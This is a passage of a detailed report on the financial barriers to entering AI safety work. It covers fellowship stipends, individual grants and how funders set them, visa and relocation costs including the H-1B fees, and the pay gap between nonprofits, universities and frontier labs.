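Now suppose she has a child and pays $400 a week for childcare all year. Her money would run out less than three weeks into the job search, and she would end the year $9,300 in debt. Even this estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes the child can live in the housing MATS provides or stay behind with someone else.

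A lower stipend leaves less for the search afterwards. A Pivotal fellow from outside London who gets £6,000 plus £2,000 for housing would spend about £3,740 on nine weeks' room and food, at the London prices used earlier. If she also pays £700 a month for a room at home, she will have about £2,800 left before tax. That would cover less than seven more weeks in London, though Pivotal's free weekday meals would help a little. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) reported that about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. The other 30% may include people who already had jobs or degrees to return to, but anyone who needed an extension and didn't get one had little time to find something else.

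### Leaving a permanent job

A fellowship that pays more than a person's current job can still leave them worse off. A civil servant on £45,000 a year earns £3,750 a month, or £11,250 over three months. LASR Labs would pay her £15,000 for the same period, but one month without work afterwards would cancel the £3,750 gain, even before counting London rent. Three months' unpaid leave from her employer would remove most of the risk, without her or LASR Labs having to pay for it.

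Notice periods can make it even harder to leave a job for a fellowship. LASR Labs sends its offers in November for a programme that starts on 11 January. An employee who has to give three months' notice can't start on time unless her employer releases her early or she resigns before she knows the result.

An unpaid bootcamp can cost an employed person weeks of pay, even if it covers their expenses. *ARENA 9.0 Call for Applicants* promises about 30 participants free travel, accommodation and food, and the organisers hope this will stop money from being a barrier to anyone. It may well do that for an unemployed graduate with no rent to pay. But the civil servant would lose about £4,300 in pay over the five weeks, unless she used up most of her annual leave.

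Most stipends are also the same for everyone. LASR Labs has taken both undergraduates and engineers with a decade at Google, and £15,000 would be a windfall for many undergraduates but a large pay cut for the engineers. GovAI is more flexible, sometimes making adjustments for exceptional senior candidates in London. In Washington, it may be able to help applicants for whom the pay is a barrier, and may let researchers, government staff and other professionals already working on relevant subjects there do the fellowship part-time on reduced pay. These offers are valuable, but applicants have to ask for them, and people who are new to the field may not want to begin by asking for more money.

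MATS has let very promising applicants with other responsibilities attend for 20 hours a week, with a correspondingly smaller stipend. Anthropic expects all its fellows to work 40 hours a week.

### Pay and the people who don't get in

This money goes only to applicants who are accepted, so higher stipends don't help the rest. By Zurek's count, many fellowships reject more than 97% of applicants. MATS, Anthropic, LASR Labs, ERA and GovAI don't give acceptance rates in their announcements, so applicants can't easily judge how much of their savings to risk.

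According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The number of applications per project ranged from five to 249.

Some of that difference may arise because the people who sent ten applications were keener or better prepared. Still, mentors judge each application separately, so sending more should improve a person's chances. Each application can require careful answers to questions about that project. A student with a free week can write ten applications for unpaid places, whereas a nurse working extra shifts may manage two.

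A few programmes pay people before making a final choice. GovAI pays applicants for the work test in its second round. MATS once had a training phase under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and participants rejected at the end of it still received $4,800. They therefore didn't have to risk their savings on being accepted, but they had to pass an earlier round of selection to enter the training phase.

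### What fellows do afterwards

A low stipend is easier to accept if the fellowship leads to a good job, and programmes report encouraging results. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. MATS gave a figure of about 80% when it recruited for summer 2026 and now gives 75%. The two MATS figures cover different groups, so the drop does not prove that jobs have become harder to find.

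Anthropic's figures matter most to someone choosing a fellowship for financial reasons, because they concern jobs at the company itself. Its posting for the 2026 cohorts said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Rumage gave a range of 25% to 50%, depending on the cohort. More recently, Anthropic wrote that over 35% of past fellows had joined it to work full-time on AI safety, and that more than 200 people had taken part since early 2025. Some fellows turn offers down, which may explain part of the gap between the offer and hiring rates. Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but a one-in-three chance of a permanent post is very good for a four-month placement.

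Unpaid programmes can also lead to jobs. Ariel Gil's AI Standards Lab began as a project at AI Safety Camp. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, Gil guessed that without the camp, starting full-time work in the field would have taken at least a year longer. The camp chose this testimonial for an appeal to donors, so it is not evidence of what usually happens.

The employment figures also come from the programmes themselves, which have an interest in good results. They select very strong applicants, many of whom might have found work in AI safety anyway. And "working in AI safety" does not always mean earning a salary. LASR Labs notes that many of its alumni are continuing with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in doctoral programmes, and some may be living on another stipend.

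For someone with little money, how long it takes to find paid work matters as much as whether they find it. These percentages would count two fellows equally if both had jobs a year later, even if one started work immediately and the other spent eight months borrowing from her parents. MATS, LASR Labs and Anthropic could make their figures much more useful by asking alumni how many weeks they went without pay.

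## Can a short grant replace a salary?

A person who has finished a fellowship, or never got into one, can ask a funder for an individual grant. The grant pays her to study or do research independently for a set period, often six months or a year. It can match a good salary while it lasts, but she has no employer, so she pays for her own insurance and sick days. She also has to find more funding before the money runs out.

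For years, many people applied to the Long-Term Future Fund. According to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme that ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants of all kinds from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. One of them explained in *Closing the LTFF* that other funders now made similar grants and that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the fund's grants, including some to individuals, had also caused legal complications for the charity behind it.

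The fund had already shrunk. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the fund made 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025. An earlier edition warned applicants that money might arrive late.

### Where to apply in late 2026

EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million and accepts applications from individuals at any time. The new fund may suit founders better than learners, because EA Funds argues that the field already has plenty of ways to develop people, including upskilling grants, but too few ways to start organisations.

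Up to three-quarters of the old fund's remaining money is going through Lightcone Commons, where evaluators rank projects and donors choose whose rankings to follow. The managers moved most pending applications there with the applicants' consent. The first round closed to applications on 23 August, and the second closes in mid-December.

Coefficient Giving's scheme for career changers, *Career development and transition funding*, moved to BlueDot Impact on 4 September. BlueDot answers applicants faster, but its rules exclude some people whom the old scheme could help. The old scheme was open to applicants in any country and could pay for degrees and unpaid internships. It also supported one man through four months of part-time study. BlueDot requires career changers to work full-time on the transition, generally doesn't fund degrees, and can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including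 India and China.

Every year since 2023, Manifund, an online funding platform, has given budgets to people who know AI safety and let them choose whom to fund. It was raising money for another round when it published *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Applications on the platform are public, which could be awkward for someone who hasn't told her employer she wants to leave.

| Funder | Size of grant | Time to a decision |
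|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000; average $3,200 | About 5 days |
| BlueDot Impact, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000; average $63,000 | About 2 weeks |
| Manifund | Average $42,000 in 2025 | Sometimes days |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | No promise yet |
| Lightcone Commons | Set in each round | Monthly rounds planned |

The averages for Rapid Grants and Manifund include money for events, computing and organisations, so they are a poor guide to what one person can expect for living costs. BlueDot's rapid grants have become more useful to people without savings, though, because they can now pay for a person's time and living costs. The earlier terms, in BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, typically excluded a person's time and personal expenses such as meals and childcare.

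### From application to renewal

The old fund's records are still the best guide to how individual grants work. Applicants described their plans, proposed budgets and gave evidence that they had the necessary skills. Managers turned down the weakest applications without a full review. A single manager investigated each remaining application, and the fund's chair usually checked the decision quickly.

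*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. It accepted 37.4% of applications, or 50% of those that got a full review, so about a quarter must have been rejected without one. The acceptance rate was much higher than the 3% at many fellowships, although the two groups of applicants may have been very different. The median response time was 29 days.

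The fund did not always pay grants as soon as it approved them. In April 2023, it approved $220,000 for a year's work by the researcher Alexander Turner, but it had not paid the money when Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, wrote up the grant. An applicant who quits her job as soon as her grant is approved may therefore have to live on savings until the money arrives.

After paying a career transition grant, BlueDot currently requires the recipient to send brief weekly updates, attend regular check-ins and write a short report at the end. Recipients who find a full-time job early must return whatever is left of the grant.

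The Long-Term Future Fund gave more money to people whose first grants had gone well, but they had to ask for it. Max Kaufmann, an early-career researcher, got $7,000 in April 2022, $20,000 for four months in November and $45,000 for nine months the following March. The last two grants paid at a rate of $60,000 a year. An employee on that salary would not have had to justify keeping it after four months.

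### Very different pay for six months' study

The fund's list of grants includes several for six months of upskilling, sometimes combined with research. Doubling each one gives an annual rate:

| Purpose of the grant | Six months | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study of machine learning | $4,524 | $9,048 |
| Study and research, and starting a group in Buenos Aires | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Study of mathematics and AI, plus nonprofit projects | $14,136 | $28,272 |
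| Study and a course before joining the British civil service | $14,488 | $28,976 |
| Study and research projects | $26,150 | $52,300 |
| Self-study and work with researchers | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Further study of machine learning | $55,000 | $110,000 |
| A set curriculum and a project | $65,000 | $130,000 |

The largest grant was more than 14 times the smallest. Among grants for a full year, one person got $14,000 to study and work on related projects, and another got $110,000 to upskill.

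Some of the gap has ordinary causes. Rent is lower in Buenos Aires than in San Francisco, some grants covered course fees, and some recipients may have had other income. But the fund also based grants partly on what each person could earn elsewhere. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds at the time, said managers often offered new grantees roughly 70% of the pay they would expect for similar industry jobs in the place where they planned to work.

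Managers compared that figure with the amount requested. If the two were close, they paid the request. Otherwise they considered changing the amount, but were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one. This favours people who know what to ask for. A newcomer who requests only enough for rent and food, because she doesn't want to seem greedy, may get only that amount.

Industry pay is hard to estimate for someone who is still learning, since companies don't usually hire people to study. A manager has to look at what the person could already earn, so two people may get different amounts for the same course. Suppose an engineer who could earn $180,000 a year and a teacher who could earn $60,000 take the same six-month course in the same city. At 70% of those salaries, the engineer gets $63,000 and the teacher gets $21,000. If each spends $3,500 a month, the engineer has $42,000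 left before tax and the teacher has nothing left. The engineer probably also had more savings to begin with.

In practice, managers could be more flexible. A guest manager wrote in an online discussion that the fund would probably pay less than 70% of expected pay to someone who could earn $300,000, and might pay 100% or more to someone who could earn $50,000. He also considered local living costs and whether the applicant had a family. If the teacher got 100%, she would receive $30,000 and have $9,000 left, still far less than the engineer would have.

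Parikh's main argument for the higher grants was that many grantees had excellent prospects elsewhere. Some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and he expected lower grants to push some people into private industry. This is a good reason to pay the engineer more if the fund wants him and he would otherwise turn the grant down, but it doesn't justify giving the teacher too little to live on while she looks for her next position.

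### Does a 30% pay cut deter cheats?

One reason Habryka gave for paying less than industry does was that he worried "grifters" would apply, because a grant came with less supervision than a job, which might let them get away with producing little. He wanted grants high enough to attract talented people but too low to tempt anyone who was only after the money.

The discount works only if a manager estimates the person's prospects correctly. Someone who could earn $100,000 loses $30,000 a year by taking a grant, while someone who could earn only $50,000 but convinces a manager that he could earn $100,000 gains $20,000. The rule therefore most deters people with good alternatives, who have the least reason to cheat. Weekly updates, like those BlueDot requires, seem a better way to deal with weak supervision.

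In a comment on the forum copy of the report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023), a reader asked why fund managers didn't use academic pay as the benchmark instead, since most individual grantees seemed to be doing academic-style research and universities publish their pay scales. One reply was that professors also get prestige and tenure, which the fund couldn't offer, so it had to compete with money. Commenters also disagreed about how much academics earn. One found a Berkeley computer science professor paid over $300,000, and another found one paid $150,000. Others pointed out that most grantees were closer to the level of doctoral students, postdocs or new professors, and that academics can often earn extra money from consulting.

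A single academic pay scale would treat applicants equally, since an engineer and a teacher at the same stage of research would receive the same amount. But if the fund based the scale on a doctoral student's stipend, it would be a poor deal for beginners. A doctoral student can count on an income and a supervisor for years, while the grantee has neither after six months. An equal rate could work well if it were higher than a student's stipend, but the fund might still lose some of the engineers it wanted.

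### When the fund ran short in 2023

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been one of the largest donors to effective altruism causes, and money for AI safety fell just as more people were asking for it. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to an average of 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.

The fund's managers raised their bar for grants at the end of 2022. Asya Bergal, the chair, calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. The fund still ran short of money. By July 2023 it had about $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month, so it put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants that had passed the higher bar.

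Applicants whose grants were on hold had qualified for funding but could not start. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after raising more money, but applicants could not count on that to pay rent. Many people applying then had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their research, so they were looking for money at the same time.

The funding shortage also slowed replies. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) put the median wait at about a month and the average at two months, and called this "obviously very bad". Managers were holding some applications while they waited for donations and trying to pass others to different funders. With less money to give, they also spent longer on close decisions. The fund had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff for around 250 grants a year.

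One critic replied that the average included many easy decisions, so people with harder cases presumably waited longer. The fund's website had promised an answer within eight weeks, but the critic understood that some applicants heard nothing by then and had to send several emails and wait weeks more to find out what was happening. Another commenter, who had raised money for charities, defended the fund and guessed that traditional foundations take three to six months. That comparison is fair to the staff, but a charity can usually pay its workers from other income while it waits, whereas an applicant without a job has to live on her savings.

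Someone else suggested paying half of each grant immediately and the rest when donations recovered. This would have let more people start, but with three months' secure income instead of six. Someone warned in reply that splitting the grants would add paperwork and push researchers towards quick results.

### What a grant leaves the recipient to pay

The fund acknowledged that its grants came without health insurance or an office, and often offered less financial security than a job. Habryka thought that self-employed people needed 20% to 40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes, administration and similar costs. If so, a $35,000 grant for six months is worth only as much as a salary of $25,000 to $29,000. Under the 70% rule, someone who could have earned $50,000 in those six months would receive that grant, which would replace only 50% to 58% of their salary.

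Habryka may have intended managers to add the extra 20% to 40% after subtracting the 30%. They would then pay $42,000 to $49,000, which is close to the original salary. But the procedure Parikh described has no separate step for this, so applicants had good reason to include these costs in their budgets themselves.

Grant recipients may owe more tax than they expect. American employers pay half of their employees' Social Security and Medicare taxes, while self-employed people pay the full amount. Whether a grant counts as self-employment income depends on its terms and the recipient's circumstances. BlueDot Impact doesn't issue American tax forms for its career grants, and recipients have to get their own tax advice.

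Gaps between grants lower the pay further. If a person waits two months without income for each six-month grant of $35,000, the money has to cover eight months, which lowers her annual rate from $70,000 to $52,500. A two-week wait would lower it to about $64,600. As with fellowships, she can avoid most of this loss by applying early, but she may then have only four months' work to show.

A grantee has no employer to give her paid leave. If she is ill for six weeks of a six-month grant, she may keep all the money, but she loses almost a quarter of her working time, and the next funder will judge her on what she finished. New parents have an even harder time. If a grantee's baby arrives in the fifth month, the grant ends a few weeks later, when it is hardest for her to apply for another.

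A recommended grant can also be withdrawn. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety funder, withdrew one it had announced three days earlier. According to Manifund, it objected to the recipient's public statements. Such withdrawals are probably rare, but they are another reason not to resign before the money arrives.

Non-renewal is far more common, and to some extent funders intend it. In Zhang's discussion, another manager said the main benefit of many beginners' grants was the chance of finding someone surprisingly good at research. A fund with this aim tries many people and keeps funding the few who do best. This makes sense for donors, but most beginners should expect to need a job afterwards. Thomas Larsen, also a manager, recommended $50,000 for six months of research by Joseph Bloom but still encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations, because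 Larsen thought people were generally more productive there.

### Paying for the gap between jobs

Grants are better suited to gaps with a known end. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave someone $12,000 for two months' living expenses while they waited to join an American think tank. It gave another person $11,500 for four months of research before an AI governance programme. This bridge funding covers the time between two paid positions. Recipients already have their next position arranged, so they don't face the worst risk of an upskilling grant, which is finishing with neither a job nor savings.

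The funder has to answer quickly, though. Coefficient Giving aimed to reply within six weeks, but a two-month gap would be mostly over by then. BlueDot's five-day decisions could help the MATS fellow in the earlier example, who needed $2,400 for the four weeks before her extension. She would need a worthwhile project for those weeks, because BlueDot expects recipients to make progress on something.

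Coefficient Giving also asked recipients to declare any other income during the grant, and could change the amount. This prevented it from paying twice for the same months, but it could also stop people from building up savings. If a grantee earned $3,000 from weekend tutoring and the funder cut her grant by $3,000, she would have no extra savings for her job search when the grant ended.

BlueDot requires applicants to explain what its money would change, such as letting them start sooner or work full-time. They don't have to show that they couldn't make the move without it, so an applicant with rich parents can qualify. This spares people an intrusive means test, but some of the money may go to people who would have managed anyway.

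### What happens to people who get upskilling grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's report lists what upskilling grantees planned to study, but not how many later found work in AI safety. The fund's managers later reviewed a few larger grants. Zhang, for example, reviewed a $200,000 grant for a forecasting website more than a year after it was made and was still unsure how much good it had done. The effect of six months of private study on a career is even harder to judge.

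Coefficient Giving has published four success stories. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree with the funder's help and now tests AI models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bryce Cai planned to spend three to six months on self-study but switched to an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, which then hired him. Robi Rahman studied part-time and then joined the research organisation Epoch AI. Cecil Abungu used a first grant to move from constitutional law into AI governance and a second to support his doctorate at Cambridge.

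The funder chose these stories, so they show several ways a grant can help but not how often grants succeed. Cai thought that without his grant, he would have moved into AI safety several months later. Abungu said he would probably have had to do other work to pay for his doctorate. If Cai's case is typical, many grants speed up careers that would have happened anyway. That is valuable, but it is a smaller effect than bringing in someone who would otherwise have stayed out.

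The 2023 hold could help to separate the two effects. The fund had scored applications, and people just above the cut-off got their money while people just below it had to wait. The two groups were probably similar in ability, so comparing their jobs a few years later would give a rough idea of how much the grants mattered. The fund would need to exclude people whose held grants were eventually paid, or count them separately. It could also ask who carried on without the money and how they paid their rent.

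## What do relocation, visas and travel add to the cost?

The best-known paid fellowships take place in Berkeley, London, Cambridge and Washington, so newcomers who live elsewhere usually have to move for two or three months. The programme may cover their flights and housing, but they may have to pay upfront. Those coming from another country also need permission to work, and having enough money doesn't guarantee they'll get it.

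### Cash before the first stipend

Someone moving to London or Berkeley on her own usually pays for the journey, a deposit and the first month's rent before any stipend arrives. If the deposit equals a month's rent, she needs two months' rent in savings, plus the fare. She pays visa fees even earlier, and can lose them if the embassy turns her down. Most people coming to Britain for more than six months must also pay a health surcharge in full when they apply for the visa. The surcharge generally applies to someone moving to London for a permanent job but not to a twelve-week fellow.

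Relocation payments like LawAI's and Pivotal's help, but their timing can matter as much as their size. Suppose the London learner with £3,600 in savings wins a fellowship that will eventually reimburse her moving costs. She spends £2,000 on her journey, visa and deposit, which leaves £1,600. Her first month in London costs £1,800, and her stipend arrives at the end of it, so she runs out of money a few days before she is paid. The learner whose parents gave her £1,800 could cover the shortfall.

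A credit card would also solve the problem for people who can get enough credit. At 2% interest a month, borrowing £2,000 for two months costs about £80, which is small next to the stipend. But a recent graduate with debts may not be able to borrow that much, and someone who has just arrived in a country often has no credit history there. Both can be short of cash even though the money is certain to arrive.

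Programmes can fix this cheaply by booking flights themselves, renting rooms in their own name, or paying the first month's stipend before the fellow travels. Advancing £2,000 to each of 30 fellows would tie up £60,000 for a few weeks, and the programme would lose money only if a fellow took the advance and dropped out. MATS doesn't say in its announcement whether it buys fellows' tickets or reimburses them, so an applicant with little cash has reason to ask before accepting.

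Relocation payments rarely take into account the other costs that continue at home. The fellow may still owe rent on her old flat, as in the earlier example. If her partner gives up a job that pays £2,500 a month to come with her, the household loses £7,500 over three months, half of what LASR Labs pays a fellow for the whole programme. He may also need his own permission to work, and three months leaves little time to get it and find a job. If he stays behind, he keeps his wage but has to look after any children alone or pay someone to help.

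### Visa support or existing permission to work

MATS offers "J1 visa support, if needed". The J-1 is an American visa for exchange visitors, including researchers. Each visitor needs a sponsoring organisation, and sponsors charge fees. One sponsor, Cultural Vistas, lists compulsory fees for the programme, for insurance and for the government database that tracks exchange visitors (*Our Programs*). Another, CIEE, requires visiting scholars to buy its emergency medical travel plan even if their host already insures them (*Frequently Asked Questions*). MATS doesn't say which of these fees it pays.

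A fellow who can't get an American visa may be able to go to London instead, but would need British permission for the placement. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism website, described London as a fallback for that cohort. The listing's text is marked as AI-generated, so later applicants should check with MATS.

Anthropic required fellows in its May and July 2026 cohorts to have full-time work authorisation in the United States, Britain or Canada, and to live in that country during the programme. It did not sponsor visas for fellows, although it does for many of its permanent staff and keeps an immigration lawyer to help. It doesn't explain the difference. Four months may have seemed too short to justify the paperwork, or the visas that suit employees may not suit fellows.

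| Cost or condition | When it arises | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic, May and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to work | Before the start | J-1 support | Fellow must already have it or get it alone |
| Travel | Before the start | Covered | None listed |
| Housing | On arrival | Covered | None listed |
| Working remotely | Throughout | Exceptional cases | Possible within the three countries |
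| Rent on a home elsewhere | Throughout | None listed | None listed |
| Partner's lost pay | Throughout | None listed | None listed |

A programmer in Nairobi who has no right to work in any of the three eligible countries couldn't join Anthropic's fellowship even if it doubled its stipend of $3,850 a week. Most work visas require an employer or approved organisation to sponsor the applicant, and she can't buy that sponsorship herself. Higher pay would probably also make it slightly harder for other newcomers to get in, by attracting more experienced applicants who already have the right to work. Anthropic could help her by sponsoring a visa or by letting her work from Kenya, if the law and its own security rules allowed it.

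Foreigners who graduate from American universities can often work in the US for up to three years under Optional Practical Training, so parents who pay for an American degree may also be buying their child the right to join a fellowship like Anthropic's later. An equally good programmer who studied cheaply at home doesn't get this right. The advantage may not last. National Law Review's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026) described press reports that, as of August, the government was considering charging $100,000 for this permission.

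Students who haven't graduated can sometimes do a placement as part of their degree. In August 2026 the government tried to restrict this to training that a degree requires of every student, which would have ruled out optional internships taken for credit. According to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026), a federal judge suspended the restriction on 17 November. The case continues, so a student planning a summer fellowship in 2027 can't be sure which rule will apply.

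Anthropic's rules can be more generous than those of MATS for people who have work authorization. A father in Leeds can join from home while his partner keeps her job and his children stay at the same school, whereas MATS would prefer him to come to London or Berkeley. MATS is still the better fit for the single programmer in Nairobi.

### When the fellowship ends

Exchange visitors can arrive in the United States no more than 30 days before their programme begins and have 30 days to leave after it ends, according to the State Department's *Common Questions*. A J-1 fellow who finishes MATS on 10 April 2027 would have to leave by about 10 May unless she had an extension or another visa. That gives her about four weeks to look for a job in Berkeley, compared with the ten weeks the American fellow spent in the earlier example. Living at home afterwards may be cheaper, but she will be applying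 from abroad, and employers will know they have to arrange a visa before she can start.

Even an extension can cause difficulty, because J-1 visa categories have different time limits. University of Alabama's *j 1 exchange visitors* says that short-term scholars can stay for at most six months and can't extend. Twelve weeks at MATS plus a six-month extension comes to almost nine months. CIEE does not let short-term scholars transfer between sponsors either. Research scholars can stay for up to five years, but people who have held a J visa before may have to wait 12 or 24 months before qualifying. MATS's announcement doesn't name the category it uses, so a foreign applicant counting on an extension should find out early. The summer 2026 listing placed the extension phase in London, which would avoid the American limit but require a second move and a British visa.

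The usual route to a permanent American job is the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers that an employer has to request. The government issues 85,000 new ones a year under a cap, including 20,000 for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. It chooses among the requests by a lottery that now favours better-paid jobs, which puts beginners at a disadvantage.

The lottery's timing is also awkward, because employers normally enter it in March for jobs that start in October. A winter fellow would need an employer willing to enter her before she had finished her research project. Even if she won a place, she would have to go home in May and wait nearly five months to start work, in most cases without American pay. A summer fellow who finished in August would have to wait until the following March to be entered.

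Universities and some nonprofit and government research organisations are exempt from the H-1B cap, so they can request an H-1B at any time of year without entering the lottery. A foreign newcomer might sensibly choose a university post over a better-paid one at a company for that reason alone. Charitable status is not enough to qualify for the exemption, and an AI safety nonprofit that mainly does research has a better case than one that campaigns or runs courses. Some J-1 visitors have to spend two years in their home country, or get a waiver, before they can take an H-1B.

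### The $100,000 payment for H-1B workers

Ordinary government fees for an H-1B come to about $3,380 for most employers, according to National Law Review's *First Circuit Keeps Block on H-1B $100,000 Fee* (2026). In September 2025 President Trump added a $100,000 payment for many new workers coming from abroad. The order was due to lapse after a year, but on 18 September 2026 he extended it to 21 September 2027. *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (Caldwell, 2026) reported that more than 700 requests had included the payment by then.

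Employers do not currently have to pay the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal court in Massachusetts struck the policy down in June 2026, partly because it considered the payment a tax that the president had no authority to impose. A court in Washington had reached the opposite conclusion six months earlier, as National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) explains. On 30 September a California court also blocked the payment, including the extension. The government has appealed and was still trying to reinstate the payment in December, according to Foresight Law Offices' *The 100,000 Dollar H 1B Visa Fee Hurdle* (2026).

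The payment depended on where the worker was, and universities and nonprofits had no general exemption. Republic World's *After Court Setback, Trump Administration Proposes Fresh $103,265 Fee On H-1B Visas* notes that it covered universities, hospitals and research institutions. Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) lists exemptions for people who change their status while in the United States and people who already hold an H-1B. A limited exception also covers workers, companies or industries that the government considers to be in the national interest.

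In August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a separate fee of $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, wherever the worker lived. Universities and research organisations outside the cap would not pay it. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) says the money would help pay for the wider immigration system. The public had until 24 September to comment, and the fee is not yet in force.

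Here is who would pay if both charges took effect:

| New H-1B worker | $100,000 payment | Proposed $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from abroad by a frontier lab | Yes | Yes |
| Hired from abroad by a university | Yes | No |
| Already in the country, hired by a frontier lab | Usually no | Yes |
| Already in the country, hired by a university | Usually no | No |

A research nonprofit exempt from the cap would be in the same position as the university, while one subject to it would be in the same position as the frontier lab but with much less money to pay the charges. As worded, the proposal adds the fee to all other payments, so hiring one person from abroad could cost a nonprofit subject to the cap more than $200,000 in charges alone.

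The employer pays these charges, but they may keep the worker from getting the job. A single $100,000 payment would cover the stipends of five MATS fellows, with money left over. An organisation choosing between two equally good researchers, one in Chicago and one in Bangalore, would find it hard to justify hiring the one in Bangalore.

Employers face a financial risk even while the courts block the payment. National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) warns that the government intends to collect the payment if it gets the court order lifted. If a nonprofit thinks there is a 20% chance of receiving that bill for someone it hires now, the expected cost is $20,000, about six times the ordinary fees. A small organisation might worry more about the worst case than the expected cost, since an unexpected $100,000 bill could force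 it to cancel another job.

Visa delays also add to the cost. Immigration officials have begun to approve some H-1B petitions without the $100,000 fee, but Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* (2026) reported that others had taken longer than the 15 working days that employers pay extra for. A company can often keep a foreign recruit on the payroll of an overseas office until the visa arrives, but a nonprofit whose only office is in Berkeley may not be able to, in which case the recruit has to live on her savings.

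All this gives the London programmes a limited advantage with foreign applicants. British employers generally need a licence to sponsor skilled workers, and a new organisation with three staff may not have one. Someone who moves to London for a fellowship can therefore find, three months later, that an organisation wants to hire her but can't sponsor her visa.

### Conferences and travel grants

Attending a conference costs much less than attending a fellowship, but people often go to one before they have any income from AI safety. They meet possible mentors there and hear about jobs. They pay for tickets, travel and accommodation some weeks ahead, and visitors from many countries also pay for a visa.

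A travel grant can remove most of this cost if the organisers decide early and pay in advance. Repaying receipts afterwards works badly for the people the grant is most meant to help, who may not have a credit card to cover the expense first. Late decisions also put people without savings at a disadvantage. Someone with savings can book a cheap fare in the hope of getting a grant, but someone without them has to wait for the answer, and by then the fare may have risen above what the grant covers.

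Even a full travel grant doesn't usually replace a freelancer's lost pay or cover a parent's weekend childcare. Organisers who want to know whether their grants widen access could ask applicants what they would do without one. Applicants have a reason to say they couldn't come, but organisers could compare their answers with what people did after being refused a grant.

### The case for staying at home

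Working remotely avoids nearly every cost in this section. The fellow needs no deposit, flight or second home, her partner keeps his job, and she can usually work from her own country without a foreign visa. A stipend also buys more in most places than it does in Berkeley. SPAR runs its projects remotely, which shows that mentors can supervise at least part-time research online.

The usual argument for working in person is that it helps people make contacts. A fellow who has lunch with researchers every day hears which organisations are about to hire, and a researcher who has watched her solve problems can recommend her more confidently than one who has only seen her on a weekly call. Zurek's advice about personal connections and the mid-career editor's essay both support this argument.

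The argument is reasonable, but the benefit isn't necessarily worth any price. If contacts made in Berkeley lead to jobs, people who can't get there miss those contacts as well as the fellowship. Employers could reduce this disadvantage by relying more on work samples and less on recommendations from people they know.

MATS reserves remote places for exceptional candidates, who might do well afterwards even if working remotely had hurt them. Comparing their careers with those of in-person fellows would therefore not be enough to show whether working remotely is a disadvantage. A fairer test would take fellows willing to do either and randomly choose who works remotely. Few programmes would want to run that experiment on a 12-week fellowship, but they could try it with a shorter course.

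As a compromise, a programme could run most of the fellowship online and bring everyone together for a week or two. At £1,800 a month, a week's room and food in London costs about £415, compared with nearly £5,000 for twelve weeks. Short lets cost more per night and the programme would have to add fares, but it would probably still save money. Fellows could keep their homes, and many parents who can't leave for three months could manage a week. Visitors would need to check that their visa allowed what they planned to do, and some would be refused. The programme could make the trip optional, or hold a second meeting in a country that is easier to enter.

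## How large is the pay gap between nonprofits, universities and frontier labs?

A new researcher can earn about $50,000 a year as a university postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a doctorate) or seven times as much at a frontier lab. Nonprofit salaries vary widely between those figures, and a few nonprofits match the labs. The labs also give their staff shares, which nonprofits can't do because they have no shareholders.

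### Salaries in job advertisements

Anthropic's job listing *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) offered $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco for running experiments on how to understand and steer powerful AI systems. The offer for the same job in London was £260,000 to £370,000, which is almost identical at $1.35 to the pound. OpenAI's pay starts lower, at $250,000 for *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, and goes up to $500,000 for *Researcher, Alignment*.

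Among the nonprofits, METR (2026) offers researchers $285,548 to $503,116 and is open to paying exceptional people much more. Redwood Research, which has described itself as a nonprofit, pays researchers $350,000 to $850,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research*. FAR.AI offers far less, at $100,000 to $190,000 for research engineers (*Research Engineer*) and $120,000 to $190,000 for research scientists (*Research Scientist*).

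Apollo Research no longer counts as a nonprofit. In January, Apollo Research (2026) described its move to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose and the same legal form as Anthropic. It also said it had raised money from investors to build products. Its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* listing offers £100,000 to £200,000 in London.

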